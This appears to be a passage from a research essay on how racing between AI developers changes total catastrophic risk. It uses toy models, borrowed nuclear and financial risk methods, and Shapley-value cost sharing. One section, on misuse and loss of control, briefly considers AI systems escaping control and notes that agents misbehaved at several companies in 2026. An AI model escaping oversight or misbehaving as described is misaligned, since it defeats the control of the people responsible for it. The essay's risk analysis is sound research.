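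Some catastrophes might require models from two companies. Suppose A's and B's models each pose a 1 percent risk on their own, and there is a separate 0.5 percent chance that attackers combine them to do something neither model could do alone. Even with no racing, the total risk is 1 − 0.99² × 0.995, or 2.48 percent, which is more than the 2 percent sum of the standalone risks. A total above that sum is therefore not proof that racing raised the risk.

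### What to count as no interaction

Similarly, pharmacologists have argued for decades about how to tell whether two drugs strengthen each other. Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015), in *What is synergy?*, compare two common baselines for drugs that don't interact. Bliss independence combines the drugs' effects with the same formula used for the risks from independent companies. Loewe additivity works from doses, so combining a drug with itself never looks like an interaction. The same two drugs can appear to strengthen each other under one baseline and weaken each other under the other, and researchers have tended to prefer whichever baseline predicts a smaller combined effect, because it makes the combination look more impressive. At a 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, scientists agreed that anyone who reports an interaction should name the baseline.

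Analysts of AI risk could use the same rule. If two companies' risks are independent and racing raises each from 20 to 21 percent, the total risk rises from 36 to 37.6 percent. That is still less than 40 percent, the sum of the standalone risks. Two analysts could therefore both be right if one reported that racing raised the total risk and the other that the total did not exceed the sum of the standalone risks.

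The length of the period can also affect whether the combined risk exceeds the sum of the separate risks. If two companies each pose a risk of 1 percent a year alone and 1.5 percent a year when racing, their combined risk when racing exceeds the sum of their standalone risks over one year. Over a century, each standalone risk is about 63 percent, and the sum is about 127 percent, which no combined risk can exceed. The combined risk stops exceeding the sum after 48 years, even though the companies race just as hard every year. Comparing hazard rates avoids this problem because the hazards of independent companies add up exactly, so any increase in the total hazard shows up whatever the period.

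Testing companies in pairs can miss effects that appear only among three or more. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (Katsoulis, Gomes and Bamia, 2020) divides a combined risk into the part due to pairs of factors and the part that appears only when all the factors are present. Its example uses 15,903 Greek women, of whom 1,204 died during the study. Any two of obesity, smoking and a poor diet seemed to add less to the risk of death than the sum of their separate effects. All three together seemed to add more than the sum, and the excess equaled 120 percent of the risk for women with none of the three.

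Suppose three AI companies each have a standalone risk of 1 percent. Any two restrain each other, so each pair has a total risk of 1.9 percent. With all three in the market, the restraint breaks down and the total is 4 percent. Someone who studied only pairs would conclude that competition made the companies slightly safer.

The test also needs a lot of data. In the Greek study, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 120 percent figure runs from −43 to 282 percent, so even with more than a thousand deaths Katsoulis and colleagues could not establish that the combined effect was superadditive. AI developers have caused no catastrophes to count, so any claim that their aggregate risk is superadditive has to rest on a model of how they behave.

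### When each company's risk raises the others'

The racing risk of 1.5 percent was simply an assumption. A slightly richer model derives it from how strongly the companies react to each other. Suppose that each company's risk rises by b times the sum of its rivals' risks. With n identical companies, each ends up at a risk q that satisfies

q = p + b(n − 1)q, and therefore q = p/(1 − (n − 1)b).

Suppose five companies each have a standalone risk of 1 percent, and b = 0.1. Each company's four rivals have a combined risk of 4 percent, and a tenth of that raises the company's own risk to 1.4 percent. The rivals' risks rise by the same amount, so their combined risk is now 5.6 percent, which raises each company's risk to 1.56 percent. The increases get smaller with each round, and each company's risk settles at 0.01/0.6, or 1.67 percent. The total risk is then 1 − (1 − 0.0167)<sup>5</sup>, or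 about 8.1 percent, while the standalone risks add up to 5 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues describe this kind of process as a ratchet, in which each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others until none wants to go further. *Against racing to AGI* assumes a response in the same direction when it argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Neither paper gives a value for b, which would be hard to estimate.

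A very small b is enough, though. When the risks are small, the combined risk exceeds the sum of the separate risks once b is above about p/2, however many companies there are. If the standalone risk p is 1 percent, this happens once a company's risk rises by more than about half a percentage point for every 100 points of rivals' risk.

The formula fails when there are too many companies or they react too strongly. As (n − 1)b approaches 1, each round of reactions becomes almost as large as the one before, and the predicted risk passes 100 percent. Above 1, the rounds grow without limit and the formula gives a negative risk, which is meaningless. Real reactions must eventually shrink, since a company can't cancel more tests than it planned. One simple correction is to multiply the reaction by 1 − q, which weakens it as the company's own risk rises. The table shows both versions for p = 1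 percent and b = 0.1.

| Number of companies | Each company's risk, linear formula | Each company's risk, weakening reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.11% | 1.11% |
| 5 | 1.67% | 1.65% |
| 10 | 10% | 6.4% |
| 11 | No solution | 10% |
| 12 | −10% | 15.1% |

The two versions agree closely for up to five companies, but at ten the linear formula overstates the risk by more than half. The correction is arbitrary, so we can conclude little from the figures for large numbers of companies except that strong feedback can make risk climb steeply.

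### Any company, the winner or the leader

The discussion so far has assumed that any company can cause the catastrophe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, compares this assumption with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which only the winner of the race can cause it. In that model, the total risk is an average of the companies' risks, weighted by each company's chance of winning. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends only on the leader's capability, so a second company close behind does not add to it.

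The table applies each assumption to the two companies from the first example. The percentages in its last row are the danger at the capability level the leader reaches.

| What determines the danger | Total at 1%, no race effect | Total at 1.5%, racing | Racing risk needed for a superadditive total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company's risk | 1.99% | 2.98% | More than 1.005% |
| Only the winner's risk | 1% | 1.5% | More than 2% |
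| Only the leader's capability | 1% | 1.5% | More than 2% |

Racing can greatly increase the risk of disaster without pushing the total above the sum of the separate risks. If only the winner matters, racing increases the risk by half, but the total is still below the 2 percent sum. With n identical companies, racing would have to multiply each company's risk by more than n for the total to exceed the sum. The total can also fall short when the risks are much higher. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of firms competing for shares of a growing prize, competition raises the chance of disaster from 44 to 78 percent, but two standalone risks of 44 percent add up to 88 percent.

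In a winner-only race, the combined risk can still exceed the sum of the separate risks if the companies would be very safe alone. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no rivals to beat would take every precaution. Each team's separate risk is therefore zero, so any risk the race creates exceeds the sum.

The total risk in a winner-only race can also rise without any company becoming more dangerous, if the more dangerous company becomes more likely to win. Suppose that A's risk is 1 percent, B's is 5 percent, and each is equally likely to win. The total risk is then 3 percent. If B's carelessness makes it faster and raises its chance of winning to 80 percent, the total rises to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5, or 4.2 percent.

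This assumption also affects which developer a government should help. Jensen and colleagues consider a government that can subsidize computing power for either of two developers, one of which converts it into capability more efficiently. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is almost always safer to subsidize the more efficient developer, which can then be careful and still win. If either can cause one, this can be the wrong choice when capability and safety don't conflict much, because the weaker developer takes less care as it falls further behind and could still cause a disaster.

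Jensen and colleagues find a similar reversal when one developer thinks safety is difficult and the other thinks it is easy. If the difference is large enough and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is safer to subsidize the worried developer. This doesn't hold when both can cause a disaster, probably because a complacent developer remains dangerous even if it loses. They checked these results by solving the model for many sets of values but did not prove them, so there may be exceptions.

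### What to compare the race with

The definition of superadditivity compares competing companies with companies that have no rivals. An analyst could also compare them with rivals that don't react to one another, or with companies that cooperate. These comparisons can give very different results, as in Gan's model of three labs.

Gan doesn't report standalone risks, but his formulas imply them if each lab adds a fixed hazard of its own. A lab without rivals would put only about 0.33 percent of its computing power into research and would have about a 4.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe during the takeoff period. Three such risks add up to 12.3 percent, while three racing labs create a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, about 63 percentage points more than the sum. Each figure covers a whole takeoff period, which would last 55 months for the lab without rivals and 18 months for the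 racing labs.

If one of the three labs almost stopped its research and the other two carried on as before, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 61 percent. In the model, the other two slow down somewhat in response, and the chance falls to 57 percent. Their reaction to that lab's speed therefore accounts for only about 4 percentage points of the drop. This comparison comes closer than the others to the race effect of a single company's decision, like the release that led Company B to shorten its testing.

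Labs that cooperated under a common rule would have a 6 percent chance of catastrophe, 69 percentage points lower than if they raced. Not all of that difference is due to racing, since a common rule also reflects the harm that each lab's speed does to the others.

The figures of 63, 4 and 69 points all describe the same race. The 63-point figure shows whether the combined risk exceeds the sum of the separate risks, the 4-point figure measures the effect of one company's conduct on the others, and the 69-point figure measures how much risk an agreement could remove. A regulator deciding whether a joint speed limit was worthwhile would need the 69-point figure, because the 4-point figure would greatly understate the benefit.

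### When rivals make each other safer

If b is negative, each company becomes more careful as its rivals become more dangerous. For the five companies with a standalone risk of 1 percent each, b = −0.05 would lower each company's risk to 0.83 percent and the total to 4.1 percent, compared with 4.9 percent if the companies didn't react to each other.

Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing shows how this could happen. In the earlier illustration, each level of progress raised a firm's profit by 10 percent and lowered its rival's by 6 percent, and safety advanced at half the firms' top speed. Suppose the risk of disaster is 3 percent a year whenever the technology is ahead of safety, and firms discount future profits at 12 percent a year. The same profit formula implies that a firm with no rival would race, because racing instead of pacing adds 5 percentage points a year to its profit growth.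 Its risk of disaster over ten years would be 26 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh show that two competing firms can pace at this hazard and bring the total risk to zero, although their standalone risks add up to 52 percent. Each firm knows that if it speeds up, the other will too, which would cut the extra profit growth to 2 points a year, too little to justify the danger. The two firms may also end up racing, in which case the total risk would be 26 percent, the same as for one firm alone, because only the leader's capability matters.

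With a constant hazard, two firms in this model race only if a single firm would also race. Rivalry looks harmful only when compared with cooperation, since two cooperating firms would pace at any hazard above 2 percent, while competing firms may race at hazards of up to 5 percent. The result assumes that a close rival doesn't make a firm's own progress more profitable, but a close rival probably does if customers mostly buy the best model available.

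Fear of catastrophe can also restrain countries. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), each country chooses between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and it may regard a catastrophe as worse than losing the race. Pausing becomes a country's best response once the risk passes a threshold, which depends on the gap between the countries' capabilities. The paper puts the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent, based on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers put the chance of such disasters at 10 percent or more. Those surveys record opinions, so they can't show that the real risk is above the threshold. Leaders would also have to believe the estimate for it to restrain them.

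A rival can become safer as it makes progress. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models races between countries. It finds that a capable country in second place will take large risks to win if it is very hostile to the leader. When it catches up, it no longer needs to take those risks, and the danger to both countries falls. But if the countries are only moderately hostile, or the second is not very capable, the second country won't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so its progress makes both less safe.

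Adding competitors can reduce the danger while the combined risk still exceeds the sum of the separate risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams have a 3 percent chance of disaster and five have a 1.3 percent chance when each team knows only its own capability, hostility is at half its maximum, and skill matters much more than risk-taking (μ = 5). Each team would pose no risk alone, so the separate risks sum to zero. Someone who looked only at what happens when a company enters or leaves the market would miss this, because the largest increase in danger comes with the first rival.

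### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

For deliberate misuse, it is natural to start by assuming that any one company can cause the catastrophe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes an ideal world in which no individual or small group could use AI to cause one. In reality, each capable model on the market gives attackers another chance, whether or not its developer is ahead. But if all attackers moved to the model with the weakest safeguards, and one weak model were enough, the total risk would depend only on that model, as in Polborn's analysis of risky technologies. Two companies that each raised their risk from 1 to 1.5 percent would then have a total of 1.5 percent, so the test could miss a harmful race. Attackers who combine models raise the total instead.

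Ordinary accidents better fit the assumption that any company can cause harm because, as with the medical chatbots, each company's failures mostly hurt its own users. Unless the models share a flaw, even a slight loss of care at each company is likely to make the combined risk exceed the sum of the separate risks.

Loss of control is the hardest case, and the race models disagree about whose systems could cause it. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's system because they assume that the first true AI will be extremely powerful. Fudenberg and Koh's starkest examples of disaster for their stopping model involve an unknown level of capability beyond which AI might rapidly improve itself and cause extinction. In those examples, the risk depends on when the leader crosses that level, and a second company just behind affects it only by pushing the leader forward. Gan, however, assumes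 that a loss of control at any lab would destroy them all.

The best assumption probably depends on how capable a system must be to escape and cause a catastrophe. If only the most advanced system could do it, the leader-only or winner-only assumption fits better, and a race would have to raise the danger greatly to make the total risk superadditive. If several companies' models are already capable enough, each adds its own risk. The incidents of 2026 fit the second possibility better, since agents misbehaved at several companies, not just the leading one. But none of those incidents was a catastrophe, and causing one may require a much more capable system.

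## Whether adding up developers' risks can capture their reactions to each other

The simplest way to account for several developers is to add up their risks. If every company's figure is correct and reflects how the company behaves with its present rivals, the total already includes the present effect of competition. Suppose Company A's model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and A's release led Company B to test its own model for three weeks instead of eight, which raised B's risk from 1 percent to 3 percent. The sum is 4 percent, which includes the two points that A's release added but doesn't show that A's release caused them.

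Probability theory supports adding the companies' risks together. If each company can cause at most one catastrophe in the period, the expected number of catastrophes equals the sum of the companies' separate probabilities of causing one, however closely their failures are linked. An analyst can therefore include company B's risk in the sum without knowing why B is dangerous.

### How a correct total goes out of date

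Adding up companies' risk figures gives an accurate total only if the figures describe the same moment, and they usually don't. Suppose B assesses its model in January, when it plans eight weeks of testing, and reports a risk of 1 percent. A releases its model in February and also reports 1 percent. The reports add up to 2 percent, but B has cut its testing in response to A's release, which raises B's risk to 3 percent and the true total to 4 percent. Both companies reported honestly, but B had assumed that A would go on doing what it was doing in January.

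More frequent reports would help, but they would have to be very frequent. Anthropic plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it had four rivals that each released a major model every four months, they would release three to six major models between reports.

Even a total that is correct today can't predict what one more release will do. Suppose a regulator is thinking of delaying A's next model and has the correct figures, 1 percent for A and 3 percent for B. If B is rushing because A keeps releasing better models, delaying A would make B safer too. If B is rushing to meet a deadline set by its investors, delaying A would leave B's risk where it is. The regulator's figures are the same in both cases. The change that A's decision makes to the sum is

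Δq<sub>A</sub> + Δq<sub>B</sub> + Δq<sub>C</sub> + …,

where each term is the change in one company's risk. A's own assessment covers only the first term. The others depend on how each rival would respond, which no list of present risks contains, just as a car's speed doesn't reveal how well its brakes work.

Engineers, financial regulators and economists have more elaborate ways of combining risks than adding them up. For a race between developers, the most important feature of a method is whether it accounts for how one company's conduct changes another's risk.

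### Failing together and making each other fail

The failures of two companies, A and B, are correlated if they tend to happen together. Correlation changes how often the failures coincide, but it can't change the expected number of failures if each company's own risk stays the same. When A's release causes B to test less, B's own risk rises, and so does the expected number of failures. The table shows both effects for two companies.

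| | Each company's risk | Expected catastrophes in 100 such periods | Chance of at least one | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race effect, independent failures | 1% | 2 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| No race effect, failures always coincide | 1% | 2 | 1% | 1% |
| Racing, independent failures | 1.5% | 3 | 2.98% | 0.02% |
| Racing, failures always coincide | 1.5% | 3 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

An analyst who looked only at the chance of at least one catastrophe could miss the effect of racing. That chance is lower, at 1.5 percent, for two racing companies whose models share every flaw than for two companies that don't race and whose failures are independent. But the expected number of catastrophes is higher for the racing companies.

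A shared flaw makes each company's risk higher than if no model had it. But once testers have measured each company's risk with the flaw included, learning that the flaw is shared changes only the overlap between those risks. A race effect can also leave the expected number unchanged, in the special case where A's release makes B more dangerous and C safer by the same amount. A method that holds each company's own risk fixed would miss both changes.

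### Common causes in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have long studied linked failures. A reactor has backup pumps so that one breakdown won't stop its cooling, but a batch of faulty bearings could stop all the pumps at once. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as multiple failures with shared root causes. Engineers use the category for links that could matter but whose mechanism their plant model leaves out.

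The beta factor is the simplest way to include such failures. It is the fraction, β, of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables all the similar components together. If each of two pumps fails with probability Q, the chance that both fail is about

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

If each of two pumps has a 1 percent chance of failing (Q) and a tenth of that chance comes from a shared cause (β = 0.1), the chance that both fail is 0.108 percent, about eleven times the figure for independent pumps. The expected number of failed pumps is 0.02 for any β, because β only divides a failure rate that engineers have already estimated into shared and independent parts.

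Assessments of sites with several reactors extend the idea. The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi involved more than one reactor, and the IAEA's *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023) presents a method for studying such accidents. In *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of analysis for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to an American site with two nearly identical reactors. An analyst can find how often at least one reactor would suffer core damage by adding the core damage frequencies of the two reactors and subtracting the frequency of damage to both together.

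For reactors at power, *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) reports a core damage frequency of 0.000125 a year for one reactor, or once in 8,000 years. The two reactors are damaged together about a tenth as often, so subtracting the overlap lowers the sum of their separate frequencies by only about 5 percent. In the strongest earthquakes, though, an event that damages one reactor almost always damages the other, so the sum is nearly twice the correct figure.

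The correction for overlap always lowers the total, but competition can raise the individual risks being added. Someone who applied the nuclear method unchanged to AI companies' standalone risks would conclude that the links between the companies make the simple sum too high, when a race might make it far too low.

The nuclear study also shows how much such a method can depend on assumptions. Simultaneous failures at two reactors are so rare that Cooper and Kuritzky had few data on them, so they chose cautious coupling factors, mostly 0.2 or 1, for the chance that a failure at one reactor also occurs at the other. Suppose an event hits both reactors and damages the first, and the second has an independent 1 percent chance of damage. A coupling factor of 0.2 raises that chance to 0.2 + 0.01 − 0.002, or about 21 percent, nearly all of which comes from the assumed factor.

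Nuclear assessments can account for some ways that an accident at one reactor causes damage at another. Cooper and Kuritzky looked for eight kinds of dependence between two reactors, including accidents that spread from one to the other. Fires that start in one unit and affect the other make up about 1 percent of the frequency of damage to both reactors. But this spread doesn't depend on competition, and the staff of one reactor gain nothing by skipping an inspection before the staff of the other do.

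A common-cause model would suit the flaws that AI models share. Testers could take every attack that defeats A's safeguards, try it on B's model, and use the share that succeeds as a first estimate of the overlap. But they couldn't tell from this whether A's release date had led B to shorten its tests.

### Conditional measures from finance

Before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, banks mostly measured their own risk in isolation. The usual measure was value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank does not exceed in a stated percentage of periods. If a bank's 99 percent weekly VaR is 8 percent, it loses no more than 8 percent of its value in 99 weeks out of 100.

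Adrian and Brunnermeier proposed a conditional version in *CoVaR*. CoVaR is the VaR of the whole financial system when a particular institution is in a given state. Their main measure, ΔCoVaR, is the system's VaR when the institution is in distress (with a loss equal to its own VaR) minus the system's VaR when the institution has a median week. For example, if the system's 99 percent VaR is 4 percent when a bank has a median week and 10 percent when the bank is in distress, the bank's ΔCoVaR is 6 percentage points.

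A high ΔCoVaR doesn't show that the bank would cause the system's losses. Adrian and Brunnermeier describe many small institutions that hold similar investments. One failure might not harm the rest, but whatever ruins one institution usually ruins them all, so each has a high ΔCoVaR. The measure can also miss real spillovers, because other institutions may have rearranged their investments to protect themselves.

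ΔCoVaR can give different values depending on whether the analyst conditions on an institution or on the system, but neither value shows which of them, if either, caused the other's losses. A venture capital firm, for example, may suffer badly whenever the system is in crisis, while its own bad weeks reveal little about the system. Adrian and Brunnermeier write that causal statements need a specific model, and that ΔCoVaR doesn't assign the source of the danger to particular institutions.

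*On dependence consistency of CoVaR and some other systemic risk measures* (2012) found that CoVaR can miss systemic risk where it is strongest if it is conditioned on a loss exactly equal to the bank's VaR. Conditioning on all losses at least that large gives more consistent results.

The measure is still useful for prediction. Adrian and Brunnermeier found that leverage, size and reliance on short-term funding, among other things, help forecast an institution's ΔCoVaR. Using data up to the end of 2006, their method would have predicted more than a third of institutions' ΔCoVaR during the crisis. Risk had built up while markets were calm, so measures based on current price swings would have been misleading. A long stretch without AI accidents could also mislead if it encouraged companies to test less.

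A study of AI developers could compare the share of planned tests that B cancels in months when A releases a model with the share it cancels in other months. If the share rose from 10 to 40 percent, A's releases would be a good warning sign of cancelled tests. But the rise wouldn't show that the releases caused the cancellations, because a new training method might have made both companies' models ready at once and made some of B's planned tests obsolete.

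Adrian and Brunnermeier also had far more data than anyone has about AI companies. They used weekly returns for 1,823 American financial institutions, with at least 260 weeks for each. Share prices could supply weekly figures for publicly traded AI developers, but they measure investors' losses, and a race that endangered the public might push share prices up.

### Stress tests that go beyond the first round

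In a stress test, a regulator chooses a bad scenario, such as a deep recession, and calculates each bank's losses. A basic test stops there, but one with second-round effects also includes how the banks respond. Banks that have lost money may sell assets, which lowers prices and causes losses at other banks with similar holdings, which may then sell too. Adrian and Brunnermeier consider such indirect effects more important than the direct contracts between banks. The calculation continues until another round makes little difference.

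A regulator could test AI developers in the same way. It might present a scenario in which A releases a much better model next Monday, and require each rival to state how many days it would then spend testing. The regulator would work out the new release dates, give each company a revised scenario and ask again. In this invented example, B and C each planned 40 days of testing.

| Round | B's testing days | C's testing days | Days lost by both together |
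|---|---|---|---|
| Before A's release | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| First reaction to A | 30 | 35 | 15 |
| Second round | 27 | 31 | 22 |
| Third round | 26 | 30 | 24 |

A test that stopped after the first round would miss nine of the 24 lost days. The regulator would still have to estimate how much risk the lost days added.

The main advantage of a stress test is that the regulator chooses the scenarios. If two scenarios differ only in A's release, a new training method can't explain a change in B's answer. The weakness is that the answers are hypothetical. A bank that breaches a capital rule may have to sell assets, so a regulator can partly calculate its reaction from its accounts. An AI company's reaction depends on what its managers decide under pressure, and few would write in advance that they would skip a test. The regulator could compare each company's answers with what it did after the next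 real release, and give less weight to the answers of companies that had been wrong. The regulator would also have to keep the answers secret, because rivals that learned each other's release plans might face an antitrust case.

### Releases that trigger more releases

Seismologists use self-exciting models for earthquakes, where each shock temporarily raises the rate of further shocks. An analyst could apply the same model to AI releases. The expected rate at time t is

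μ + Σ αe<sup>−δ(t − t<sub>i</sub>)</sup>,

where μ is the rate without any triggering, the sum runs over all earlier releases, t<sub>i</sub> is the date of each one, α is the immediate jump in the rate after a release, and δ is how quickly the effect fades. On average, one release directly triggers α/δ others.

Suppose the industry would release six major models a year if developers didn't react to each other. Now suppose each release raises the rate by 0.1 releases a month, and this increase halves every six weeks. Each release then directly triggers 0.2 others on average, and those can trigger more. The average rate settles at 6/(1 − 0.2), or 7.5 releases a year.

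Unlike a beta factor or ΔCoVaR, this model lets one event raise the expected number of others, so its form suits a race between developers. It needs only the dates of releases, which are public. But dates alone can't show that one release triggered another. If cheaper computing power let every developer finish an AI model in the same spring, the releases would cluster, and an analyst who assumed a constant background rate would mistake the cluster for a chain reaction.

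Competition also often changes the date of a release instead of adding one. OpenAI reportedly moved GPT-5.2 from later in December to early in the month, which left a gap where the release would have been. The self-exciting model doesn't include that gap, so it would count the early release as an extra one. More releases also don't necessarily mean more danger, so a safety estimate would have to count something like releases with shortened tests, and those dates are not public.

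### Games fitted to companies' choices

Economists can estimate how companies react to each other by fitting a game-theory model to their past decisions. They assume that each company does what is best for it given what it expects of its rivals, and they look for the payoffs that best explain its choices. They can then remove one company's release from the model and calculate what the others would have done.

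A very simple version for B uses two costs. Each week of testing costs B an amount d in lost sales. A catastrophe would cost it L, and the chance of one is 8 percent divided by the number of weeks of testing, w. B's total expected cost is

dw + 0.08L/w,

which is lowest when w = √(0.08L/d). If L is $10 billion and B chooses eight weeks, d must be $12.5 million. After A's release B chooses three weeks, which implies that a week's delay now costs it about $89 million. The risk rises from 1 to about 2.7 percent. If another release by a rival doubled the cost of delay again, B would test for about 2.1 weeks, with a risk of about 3.8 percent. This is a prediction of what one more release would do, which the simple sum couldn't supply.

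The same choices have another explanation. B's testing time depends only on the ratio of L to d, so B would also have gone from eight weeks to three if its managers had come to believe that a catastrophe would cost them $1.4 billion instead of $10 billion. If A now withdrew its model, B would go back to eight weeks under the first explanation and stay at three under the second. An analyst can't tell which explanation is right from records of B's testing, and would need separate evidence about one of the two costs, such as B's internal sales forecasts.

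Gan's estimate of how strongly competition influences developers has the same problem, and he fitted it to an assumed pace of research rather than to recorded decisions.

In an experiment, researchers set the payoffs, so they know both costs. They could use the choices that Fernández Domingos and Han recorded to test how well a fitted game predicts what people do. The early signs are discouraging, because players took far more risks at the highest risk level than a model based on earnings predicted. Simulated players wouldn't solve the shortage of data, because the language models that Pham and colleagues tested are poor substitutes for people.

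Even perfect knowledge of the payoffs might not be enough to predict how developers will react to a release. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the same two firms could either race or hold back under some hazards. A fitted game would then give two predictions of what one more release will do.

### The records an estimate would need

All the methods that could detect a race effect need information from inside the companies. For each major model, an analyst would want:

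- the number of days of testing planned and completed, with the date and reason for every change
- the planned release date, each revision of it, and the actual date
- any capability threshold that the company waived, redefined or judged the model to fall just short of
- the safeguards planned and the safeguards in place at release
- what managers knew or believed about rivals' models when they made each decision
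- the dangerous abilities and near misses that turned up later, and whether the dropped tests would have found them

Current monitoring would not show how long a company had meant to test a model, even if companies reported all the data. Ziosi and colleagues describe three kinds of data that developers and others collect after release: where people use a model, how they use it and what harm follows. They also report that disclosure is limited and that the public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports.

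Complete records would still cover very few companies. Suppose five developers each release three major models a year and hand over three years of records, for a total of 45 releases. Suppose also that about half of the releases come soon after a rival's, and that testing times typically vary by 15 days for unrelated reasons. A comparison of average testing times between the two halves would have a margin of error of about nine days in either direction, so a real cut of five days would be indistinguishable from no cut. The true margin would probably be wider, because releases by the same company are not independent of each other.

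Secrecy makes the dates unreliable, because a rival may hear rumors of a model months before its release. If B shortened its tests in March because of a rumor about A's model, and A released the model in May, an analyst with only public dates would conclude that B had acted first.

Shared shocks are harder to deal with, because collecting more records of the same kind doesn't rule them out. A new chip or a security scare can change every company's schedule in the same month. The best remedy would be a change in A's release date unrelated to B or the state of the technology. If a fire at a data center delayed A's launch by a month, and B then restored tests it had dropped, that would be good evidence that B had dropped them because of A's launch. Such accidents are rare, and an investigator would need B's internal schedule to make use of one.

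None of these records measures catastrophes. Analysts would have to rely on expert judgment to estimate how lost testing days affect risk, and Ziosi and colleagues note that researchers have barely studied when such judgment is appropriate for frontier AI or how far to trust it.

### How published assessments treat competition

Published assessments of AI risk tend to describe competition without calculating how it changes each developer's risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* names competitive deployment as one of four main routes to disaster, alongside misaligned AI, harmful use by people and failures within organizations. It gives no probability for any of them and rejects combining them in one universal equation.

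Saeri and colleagues collected probabilities and listed competitive dynamics as a separate risk. Adding their figures could count some catastrophes twice, because one caused by a rushed model could fall under both competition and whatever the model did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* avoids this by treating races as amplifying other risks. In a calculation, competition would then multiply the other figures instead of being added to them, but the paper doesn't estimate the multiplier.

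More detailed methods trace a danger step by step. Ziosi and colleagues describe one that draws on aerospace and nuclear safety and includes ways a risk can grow as it spreads through society. Another has been used to build nine models of cyberattacks, which combine estimates for each step into an overall figure. Both methods cover the path from an AI system to harm, so they leave out how one developer's launch affects another's plans. Ziosi and colleagues do discuss adding risks together, but only the different risks of a single system, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and they find even that underdeveloped.

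Companies' own safety frameworks provide few numbers to add. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. The European Union's code of practice also lets a developer express a risk as a rating such as "moderate". Nobody can add two "moderate" ratings from different companies, let alone work out how much of one company's risk is due to the other.

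Theoretical models such as Gan's, in which each lab adjusts to the others, come closest to calculating rivals' reactions. Their inputs are assumptions about typical labs, so they aren't assessments of any particular company's AI model. A developer may have privately assessed how its own launch will affect its rivals' safety, but it would have little reason to publish the estimate.

### When a forecast changes what it predicts

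Suppose somebody overcame these difficulties and published a forecast that B would test its next model for only three weeks after A's release. The forecast might embarrass B's managers into testing for longer. C's managers might respond by shortening their own tests, which would put more pressure on B. Publishing the forecast could therefore make it wrong.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of publishing a forecast. Suppose B would test for three weeks if nobody published a forecast, but otherwise tests for two weeks plus half the number of weeks in the published forecast. If the forecast is three weeks, B tests for three and a half. If it is eight, B tests for six. Only a forecast of four weeks comes true, and it has to be published to come true, because B would otherwise test for three.

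When the same companies might either race or hold back, a trusted forecaster could in effect choose the outcome by predicting it. A forecast of a race could start one, because each company would expect the others to hurry, and a forecast of restraint could equally come true.

The problem gets worse if regulators attach penalties to the figures. Adrian and Brunnermeier advise against using ΔCoVaR as an explicit target for regulators or to guide taxes on risky institutions, because institutions change their behavior in response to the rules and one another. They link this advice to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. If a regulator penalized AI developers for cancelling testing days, companies might plan fewer days from the start, and the record would show no cuts.

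Secret forecasts would avoid influencing the companies, but outsiders couldn't check them. A forecaster could instead give a sealed prediction to a regulator before a major release and publish it after the rivals had responded. Over several releases, this would show whether the method worked. However, a sealed prediction would not warn the public in time, and a warning that led B to restore its missing tests would be more useful than an accurate forecast that B would drop them.

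## Which developer should be charged for the added risk

A regulator who knew exactly how much risk competition had added would still have to decide which company should pay for it. The charge could be a tax, an insurance premium or a share of the damages after an accident. The way the regulator divides it will affect how careful each company is.

Suppose that Companies A and B would each pose a 1 percent risk of catastrophe alone. A releases a model, and B responds by cutting its testing from eight weeks to four, which raises B's risk to 2 percent. A's risk stays at 1 percent. Ignoring the slight overlap, the total risk is 3 percent, one percentage point more than the sum of the standalone risks.

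### Four ways to divide the same risk

An own-model rule charges each company for the harm its own models might do, so it charges A for 1 point and B for 2. A trigger rule charges the extra point to the company that set off the change, so it charges A for 2 points and B for 1.

A removal rule charges each company for the risk that would vanish if that company weren't there. Without A, B would test for eight weeks and the total risk would fall from 3 points to 1, so A is charged for 2. Without B, only A's 1 point would remain, so B is also charged for 2. The charges add up to 4 points, more than the total risk of 3, because one of the 3 points exists only when both companies are present, and each is charged for all of it.

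The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, avoids this double counting. A company's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the total when companies enter the market one at a time, taken over every possible order of entry.

| Order of arrival | Points added by A | Points added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 2 |
| B, then A | 2 | 1 |
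| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If B arrives second, it adds 2 points because A's presence makes it rush. If A arrives second, it adds 1 point from its own model and 1 point from making B rush. Averaging the two orders charges each company for its standalone risk and half of the extra point.

With n companies, the share of company i is

Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S of the other companies, s is the number of companies in the group, and v is the total risk from a group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the companies in S arrive before i. If A's release made a third company, C, rush in the same way as B, the total would be 5 points. A would pay for 2 of them, and B and C for 1.5 each.

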